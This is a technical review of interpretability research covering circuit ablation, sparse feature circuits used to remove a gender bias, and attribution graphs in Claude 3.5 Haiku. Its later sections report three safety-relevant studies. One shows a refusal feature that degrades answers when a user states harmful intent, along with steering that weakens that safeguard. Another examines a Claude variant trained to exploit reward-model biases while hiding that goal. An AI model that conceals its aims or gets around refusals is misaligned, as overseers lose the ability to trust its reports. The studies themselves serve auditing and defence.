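If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 of them belong to S, reuse on that prompt is 87.5%. Median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so circuits for different prompts of the same task mostly contain the same components.

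Removing any large set of components harms a model, so Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a control set. They chose the control at random from outside the circuit, with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy, which falls to 70% without the control and to 25% without the circuit. Necessity is then (70 − 25)/90 = 0.5. A fair control is not always possible. For example, the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B consists of about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, so too few remain outside it to make a matching set.

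To measure specificity, they ablated each task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit minus the average accuracy lost by ablating the others. The table also gives results for circuits made of single MLP neurons. Reuse is a median, and the other figures are averages.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
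|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across prompts | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit harmed performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Disabling the addition circuit to remove a model's ability to add would therefore also damage its answers to science questions. The difference between ablating a task's own circuit and another task's is larger with RelP, but RelP's component circuits did only slightly more damage than the controls, so they are not much better targets.

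The choice of units explains much of this result. For addition, EAP-IG selected nearly every MLP block in all five models. Wang and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small could not identify indirect objects without most of its MLP blocks, and models can probably perform few tasks after such a large ablation. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests that it has a general role.

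EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, while RelP circuits for different tasks shared only 11% to 31% of their combined components. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, so switching methods changed an EAP-IG circuit more than switching tasks did.

Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between addition and science questions, so two tasks can share components simply because almost every task needs them. This may also explain an earlier result from Jack Merullo and colleagues, who found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect object circuit also belonged to a circuit for naming the colours of objects. They took the overlap as a sign that the two tasks use a common algorithm.

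An intervention might be more precise if it targeted only the components unique to one task's circuit. Li and Subramani tested this with stricter circuits, which included only components selected for every prompt. For five of the six tasks, ablating the unique components harmed other tasks about as much as the intended task, or more. But ablating addition's unique components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

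### Circuits made of neurons

For neuron circuits, by contrast, ablating a task's own neurons did far more harm to that task than ablating another task's neurons, but few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% of neurons for one prompt is about 24,000, but on average only about 2,200, less than 1% of the model's neurons, appear for at least half of a task's prompts. These recurring neurons account for the damage in the table.

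Arora and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron circuits can be as small as circuits made of features, which is partly why Li and Subramani chose neurons. The low reuse doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that about 100 neurons can control subject–verb agreement. A small set of neurons may be enough to control a task even if thousands of others contribute a little on particular prompts, and Li and Subramani's 10% cutoff would include many of those others.

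Features behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B. A task lost about 28% more of its accuracy when its own circuit was ablated than when another task's was, compared with about 30% for neurons. Reuse was somewhat higher for features (17%) than for neurons (9%). The feature circuits had only a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits, probably mostly because of the cutoffs. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but they took the top 10% of features from only those (at most 31,100) whose activation differed between a prompt and its corrupted partner.

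Ablating a neuron circuit still does not reliably disable one task and spare the others. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the multiple-choice tasks, but ablating another task's neurons also removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks. On indirect objects, the recurring neurons had no effect in any of the five models. Judging by the feature results, this may be because the features that recur across prompts represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

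All these experiments switch off whole components, neurons or features. Li and Subramani expect the problem to extend to methods that edit entire weight matrices, because many tasks may depend on the same matrix. They think their results apply less directly to methods that change a direction in the model's activations, because these methods can change part of a component's output without changing the rest.

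## Removing a gender bias with a circuit of features

If most tasks share the same heads and MLP blocks, switching those off is too crude a way to remove one unwanted behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) built circuits from much smaller units, called features, and used them to remove a gender bias from a classifier of professions. A person read through the features in the circuit, picked out those unrelated to profession, and switched them off. Later tests have raised doubts about how hard the task was.

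### Splitting activations into features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron that matters to the profession classifier seems to fire at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues could not tell whether it helped more with gender or with profession, so they had no basis for deciding whether to remove it. Heads and MLP blocks are larger than neurons and can mix more concepts.

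Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to undo this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_i · v_i + b + ε.

Each v_i is a fixed direction that ideally stands for one concept, and f_i is how strongly that concept is present, which is zero for most features on any given token. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Training minimises

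‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ f_i,

where x̂ is the sum without the error. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second makes it costly to use many features at once. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

Suppose the activation at one word in a biography is 2.0 · v_nursing + 1.5 · v_woman + b + ε. Changing the 1.5 to zero removes the concept "woman" and leaves "nursing" unchanged. If both directions are spread over many neurons, changing a single neuron can't separate the two concepts this way.

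The error term is needed because the dictionaries are imperfect. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the errors account for 1% to 17% of the variance in activations, depending on the location. Replacing the residual stream after one layer with its reconstruction raises the model's average loss by 0.24 to 0.58. A rise of 0.5 typically cuts the probability of the right next token by about 40%, so dropping the errors would damage the model being studied. Marks and colleagues keep each error as a separate node. The model then computes exactly what it did before, and the circuit shows how much of a behaviour passes through parts that nobody can interpret.

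The features are easier to interpret than neurons, though far from perfectly clear. Machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety rated both for interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random features 53. Among the units with the largest effect on the profession classifier, neurons averaged 36 and features 82.

### From features to a circuit

To find out which features matter, Marks and colleagues use the same gradient estimates as EAP-IG, averaged over ten steps. The biographies have no corrupted partners, so the comparison value for each feature is zero:

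score(f) = (0 − f) · average gradient of m with respect to f.

Here m is the classifier's loss. If a feature has an activation of 1.5 and the average gradient is −0.2, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.3. The method sums these scores over the tokens in a biography, averages them over biographies, and keeps every feature or error whose score is above 0.1 or below −0.1.

Edges get a similar score. For an edge from feature u to a later feature d, it is

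(0 − u) · (gradient of d with respect to u) · (gradient of m with respect to d),

with everything between the two held fixed so that only the direct connection counts. If u is 2 and the gradients are 0.5 and −0.2, the score is 0.2, well above the threshold of 0.01 for edges.

Marks and colleagues tested these circuits on subject–verb agreement, including sentences that begin "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes were enough to recover more than half of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to recover half. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons.

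The comparison somewhat favors the features, because an error node counts as one node although it is a whole vector. Without the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits could not reach the model's full performance. The test also skips the first third of each circuit, where components respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences. The circuits that people labelled explain much less. For agreement across a relative clause, the team chose circuits small enough to annotate, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

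### The biographies

The intervention is called SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Marks and colleagues tried it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. They made two sets. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every answer right by looking at gender alone. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, which makes it possible to tell the two strategies apart. SHIFT may use only the ambiguous set:

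1. Average the language model's activations over each biography, and train a linear classifier on them to separate professors from nurses.
2. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers.
3. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous biographies, with those features still switched off.

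In the third step, the person looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and the words the feature makes more or less likely. One feature responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes "husband" and "née" more likely, so the researchers removed it. They kept another that responds to "RN" and "nurse". They removed 55 of the 67 features they judged in Pythia and 43 of the 46 they judged in Gemma.

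The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced set. Gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender instead of their job, so the ideal is 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
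| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Keyword classifier | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
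| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matches the oracle, which, unlike SHIFT, had balanced labels. Retraining matters most in Gemma, where removing the features also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions. Retraining restored that ability without bringing the bias back, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. This was presumably because the classifier had little information about gender left to use.

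Choosing which features to remove by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with gender labels. It worked better on Pythia's worst group and somewhat worse in Gemma. Removing neurons worked badly even when the researchers used gender labels to choose them, because the neurons that carry gender also help to identify the profession.

The keyword classifier is a stronger baseline. Its only inputs are a biography's similarity to each of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", so it needs no dictionary or circuit. In Gemma it did much better than SHIFT without retraining, but in both models it did worse than SHIFT with retraining.

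Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT can remove an unwanted signal without anyone knowing in advance what it is. The experiment doesn't really test this, since the people judging the features had built the gender bias into the data. SHIFT also uses only the list of features, not the edges that make the list a circuit.

### Dictionaries, judgements and computation

Training the SAEs takes more computation than any other step, and it must be done before a circuit can be found. Marks and colleagues trained 19 SAEs for Pythia-70M, one for the embeddings and three for each of its six layers, on about two billion tokens each. Together they contain more than 600,000 features. For Gemma, the team used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, instead of training their own. They describe the computation needed for training as large but one-time, and give no figure in GPU-hours.

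Finding a circuit takes little computation by comparison. The simplest estimate takes the same three passes as EAP, however large the dictionary is. The ten-step version takes more passes but is more accurate in the early layers. It still required little enough computation for the team to produce circuits for thousands of behaviours in Pythia. An algorithm had identified these behaviours by clustering ordinary text, and the team left nearly all of the circuits unlabelled.

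People still have to do the labelling. The two biography circuits required 113 judgements, and the paper doesn't report how long they took. Marks and colleagues warn that different annotators may label the same feature differently.

Yin and colleagues later applied CircuitLasso, their regression method, to the biography task in models of up to nine billion parameters. They report accuracy comparable to SHIFT's with substantially less computation, but their timings don't include the human inspection.

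Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Claude agreed moderately with people after the researchers had labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the instructions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude tended to miss features related to a concept. The researchers also found that a single SAE of a newer type could do well, whereas the original experiment had used SAEs throughout the model.

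### The same result from deleting words

The most damaging test of the biography experiment appears in an Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*. The post divides the 55 features removed from Pythia into ten from the embeddings, where the model has only looked up each token, and 45 from later stages.

| Features removed from Pythia, without retraining | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
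|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 in the embeddings | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The 45 elsewhere | 84.0% | 58.5% |

Features that can only reflect individual tokens, such as "she" or "Mr", were therefore enough to get most of the benefit. Deleting such words also works. The post describes removing pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies and training an ordinary classifier on what remained. Using activations from an early layer of Pythia, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A classifier that used only the embeddings of another model reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

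Deleting words does require someone to know that gender is the problem. Still, the post fairly concludes that the dataset is too simple to show whether SHIFT has any advantage over methods that take less effort, which doesn't mean that SHIFT fails.

### SHIFT as a test of dictionaries

Most later uses of SHIFT have turned it round, using the bias to evaluate the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues score an SAE by how much of the possible improvement it delivers:

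score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before).

By this formula, the original Pythia experiment without retraining scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. To avoid needing a judge, they also tried using labels for the unwanted concept to choose the features. This takes only seconds, but it loses SHIFT's main advantage, which is not needing such labels.

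Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, added this score to a standard set of tests under the name Spurious Correlation Removal. A related test checks whether removing one class's features leaves the other classes unaffected. They ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, separated concepts best, although they scored slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction.

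These rankings now look unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated SAEs repeatedly during training, when a sound score should rise. Both scores fell when the tests removed 500 features. With only ten features removed, the bias score still fell for two of four SAEs. On artificial data with known true features, better SAEs scored worse when the tests removed many features. Chanin concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs. That weakens comparisons such as the one in *Aligned Training* (2026), which uses the bias score as evidence for a new way of training SAEs. It does not undo the original result, because Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy directly.

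### Why a chatbot would be harder to change

The unwanted cue in the biography experiment is a familiar concept that shows up in particular words. Marks and colleagues have in mind a harder case, in which people reward a model for answers they approve of. Doing what the person wants and doing what looks good to the person can then earn the same reward throughout training. A judge would have to separate the features for these two aims, and many features might serve both. For example, a feature that tracks what the user believes could help a chatbot flatter the user or explain something clearly.

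The classifier also only has to choose between two professions, so it doesn't matter if Pythia can no longer use "she" correctly after the removal. A chatbot needs its gender features for ordinary conversation, and switching them off everywhere would harm answers that have nothing to do with bias. Even on the two-profession task, Gemma needed retraining to recover its accuracy.

Checking the result would also be harder. The balanced biographies show at once whether the gender bias has gone, but there may be no equivalent set for a chatbot's aims, particularly if it behaves well whenever people test it. The method also leaves in place anything the dictionary misses. In Gemma, some features that respond mainly to the beginning-of-text token had large effects but no clear meaning, so Marks and colleagues didn't inspect or remove them.

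The Alignment Forum post proposes tests closer to these problems. One is to use SHIFT to improve a classifier that detects deception. Another is to remove irrelevant features from a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training, and see whether the chatbot becomes less sycophantic. Marks and colleagues had suggested the second test, but the post reports no known attempt at it.

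## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Marks and colleagues could edit a classifier using a list of its features, but such a list doesn't show how a model gets from one concept to the next. Anthropic's interpretability team tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. Their method produces an attribution graph, a map of how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Haiku. One prompt in the second paper is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

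### Replacing the MLP blocks

A sparse autoencoder's features describe what is present at one point in a model, but not the computation that produced it. Transcoders predict an MLP block's output from its input, so their features can replace the block.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

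a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ),

where JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) · a^k, summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ.

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions plus a penalty for active features, λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i), where w_i contains all of feature i's output vectors. The tanh function levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one.

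Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter because their features write to many layers at once. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. With separate transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark features also strengthened each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph leaves out. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph misdescribes the mechanism, as the same tool did in the small model of Boolean logic described earlier.

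The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The team also studied a small 18-layer research model, where a dictionary of 10 million features has an error of about 11.5%.

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output. In the 18-layer research model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives about 50% as the match for this kind of model. The figure comes from the research model, not Haiku, and Haiku's dictionary has nearly twice the reconstruction error.

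### An exact copy for one prompt

A replacement that disagrees with the original this often is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers therefore build a more accurate version for each prompt, called the local replacement model:

1. Run Haiku on the Dallas prompt and store its internal values.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, so that every head reads from the same tokens in the same proportions as in that run.
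3. Freeze the numbers by which the normalisation layers divide.
4. At each token and layer, add an error node containing whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The local model now matches all of Haiku's activations and logits on this prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match by correcting every difference between the two models, so the match isn't evidence that they use the same mechanism.

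Freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation makes the effects of features on each other linear, which means they can be added up. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) combines every direct route between the two, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

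Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, which promotes the word "Austin" (the numbers here are invented). The edge between them contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature for naming capitals contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.8, for a total of 4. Half of the "say Austin" feature's input therefore comes from "Texas", and a fifth comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

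Calculating the edges takes a backward pass for each target, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers can start from the output and trace only the most influential features.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the absolute size of each edge and scale the edges into every node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

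B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

In the example, "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies 60% of the input to the output "Austin", the influence of "Texas" along that path is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Texas" to the output would raise its total influence to 0.4.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to its important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, excluding error nodes. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default left a graph with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, while a looser threshold left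 one with 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

People then label each feature by reading examples of text that activate it. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable. Human labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, the team could check every feature on all pairs of numbers below 100, and found that a feature they had taken to mean "the sum ends in 5" actually meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

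Finally, the researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. For example, several features might respond to Texas, including one that responds mainly in texts about the state's law and government. That difference doesn't matter for this question, so the features go in the same supernode. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

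### From Dallas to Austin

In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so Haiku combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They had chosen the feature labels and groups before these tests. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

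They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found by tracing the same question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the middle step, because the prompt doesn't mention California.

Some of the other confirmations are less informative than they look. With attention frozen, changing a feature must change the features it feeds directly, because the graph's edges come from the same weights. The informative effects are further along the chain, especially on the output. The researchers also needed strong interventions. They usually set a feature to a negative multiple of its value, because setting it to zero often changed the answer too little. Swapping in a place that isn't a US state sometimes took a larger change than swapping in a state. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several layers and used the one where the intervention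 had the greatest effect.

Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of a feature's influence on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain of them.

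Each graph covers only one prompt, but some evidence suggests that the Dallas result is not unique to Haiku. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling, notes that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B.

### How often the graphs help, and what they cost

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what Haiku does on the prompt.

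When a graph is readable, they say, a trained researcher can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the work at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. If the unsuccessful prompts took as long as the successful ones, each useful graph would take four to eight hours before any testing. This is still far less work than a new research project for every behaviour, and it doesn't require building a task dataset first.

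The saving depends on having already trained a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU, and training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. They give no estimate for Haiku, whose largest transcoder was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

One cause of the failures is that a dictionary learns from typical text and represents unusual text badly. For example, one prompt asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Poor representation of unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, since people trying to get around safeguards often use such text.

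Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about the invented name "Michael Batkin".

Features can also be too specific. Across twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve. This makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. Larger dictionaries made the features even more specific.

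### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing attention preserves the information each head moved but discards the reason it attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, whose options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces Haiku's answer, "B", to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how Haiku selected B over the other two options. The team therefore calls its graphs essentially useless for prompts like this.

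Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a remedy four months later. Lieberum and colleagues had split Chinchilla's queries and keys into an average and a remainder. The new method splits them into features, so a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ q_i · k_j · (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors.

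Here q_i and u_i are the activation and direction of a query-side feature, k_j and v_j are the activation and direction of a key-side feature, and W_QK comes from the head's weights. Each pair of features raises or lowers the score.

In the question about the war, a feature for correct answers is active on "1945". It interacts with a feature at the end of the prompt that signals the need for a multiple-choice answer, causing the attention heads to attend to option B. Suppressing the "correct answer" feature on "1945" and adding it to another option shifted Haiku's answer. This partly explains how a model can select the right text, which Lieberum and colleagues had not explained in Chinchilla.

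The new method has its own drawbacks. To keep track of which head carries each effect, Kamath and colleagues returned to sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear. They can't yet find automatically why a head ignored other tokens. Backup behaviour also complicates the tests. When they disrupted the heads that repeat a name from earlier in the text, they had to change 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many.

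### Why a stated harmful purpose changes the answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) soon tested the method on a safety-related problem in *Circuits Updates*. They wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and paired each with a statement that the user intends to do harm. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1%) with it. The researchers call this effect harm pressure. They present the study as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

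They considered three explanations:

- **Haiku no longer represents the right answer as right.** The "correct answer" feature became weaker under harm pressure, but it was still stronger on the right answer in 93% of cases. This makes the first explanation unlikely for most of the questions.
- **A late step reverses the choice.** If so, the heads that select an answer should still attend mainly to the right one. They often attended to the wrong one, so the problem arises earlier.
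- **Refusal features disrupt attention.** The evidence supports this explanation.

The refusal feature that stood out is normally active when Haiku detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers call it "refuse and redirect". It lowers the attention score by interacting with features that detect harm, and has almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. On a typical answer-selecting head, its interaction with the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

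An example with invented attention scores shows how this could work:

| Situation | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful purpose stated | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Same, with the refusal feature removed | 3 | 1 |
| Same, with more harm signal on the wrong answer | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

In the second row, the harm penalty is larger on the right answer, so the wrong answer gets slightly more attention. Removing the refusal feature removes both penalties.

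When Goel and colleagues steered against the refusal feature, accuracy rose to 93%. Changing only the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers worked equally well. Making the wrong answer look more harmful, as in the last row, raised accuracy to 81%, but required changes in more layers, including earlier ones.

Under the simple account, reducing the harm signal on the right answer should also help, since it would remove the larger penalty, but it didn't do so consistently. The researchers suggest that many features may carry the harm signal, so weakening one is not enough. They also found that error terms interact with the refusal feature in ways they don't understand.

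The study does not show that Haiku follows a plan to mislead the user. If the model reliably found the right answer and chose the other one, it would score close to zero. A score near 50% fits better with something disrupting the model's choice, though it could also mean that the model reliably switches to the wrong answer on half of the questions. The base model, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. The later training may have created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

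### The missing tests for side effects

Goel and colleagues report no measurements of side effects. They don't say how the steered model does on the same questions without a harmful purpose, on other tasks or in ordinary conversation. Most importantly, they don't say whether it still refuses dangerous requests. The intervention makes the model answer more accurately when people have said they intend harm, so it weakens a kind of safeguard, even if an unreliable one.

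Steering against the feature everywhere is likely to have side effects, because the feature is active in many conversations where Haiku refuses a harmful request. The researchers also found what looks like the same mechanism when users list medical symptoms and Haiku sends them to a doctor, and when users ask for a fake invoice and Haiku offers a template for a real one. The steering could change all of these responses. Limiting it to certain heads should have fewer side effects, because the feature keeps its other effects, but that also needs testing.

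The researchers also used the same 129 questions to find the feature and to test the steering, so the 93% may not hold for new questions. They don't report a comparison with steering other refusal features or random ones. Writing 129 pairs is a modest amount of work, but they don't report how many hours they spent or how much computation they used. In a later note in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change behaviour. That could make it easier to choose a feature, though researchers would still have to measure the side effects.

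### Tools for open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's features, but they can use the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library in May 2025, built by participants in its fellowship programme with Decode Research. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library as a response to tools that were complex and scattered across several libraries. Users can compute a graph, label it in a browser and change features to test it, provided someone has already trained transcoders for the model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training them.

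In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that researchers already understood. On Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, contributors from several research groups argue that existing tools are imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions.

Other work applies attribution graphs to longer text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, using a separate transcoder for each layer. The hypothesis is that the graph's shape can help show whether the step is correct.

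*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages features over a whole turn of a conversation, so one graph can cover far more text. The researchers tested this with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) of twelve paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. They asked eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" should draw on the instruction to solve mathematics step by step. Each time, the relevant paragraph received a larger share of the attribution than with a neutral question. However, the prompt was artificial, and finding the relevant paragraph is much easier than explaining what the model does with it.

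### Uses in audits

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues examined a variant of Claude that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model exploits known biases in reward models, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and tends not to reveal this when asked. Features representing these biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant.

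The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best soup ingredient in one word. The graph showed a weak path from the bias features to this answer and stronger paths from general cooking features, such as those for herbs. Training therefore seemed to have built a habit of recommending chocolate alongside the broader goal. Steering against the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

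The researchers knew about the hidden goal before they drew the graph, so this case doesn't show that the method can find an unknown one. Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating the method's readiness for safety audits. They say it may well miss the computation that matters, and that a search that finds nothing should only slightly reduce concern about a model.

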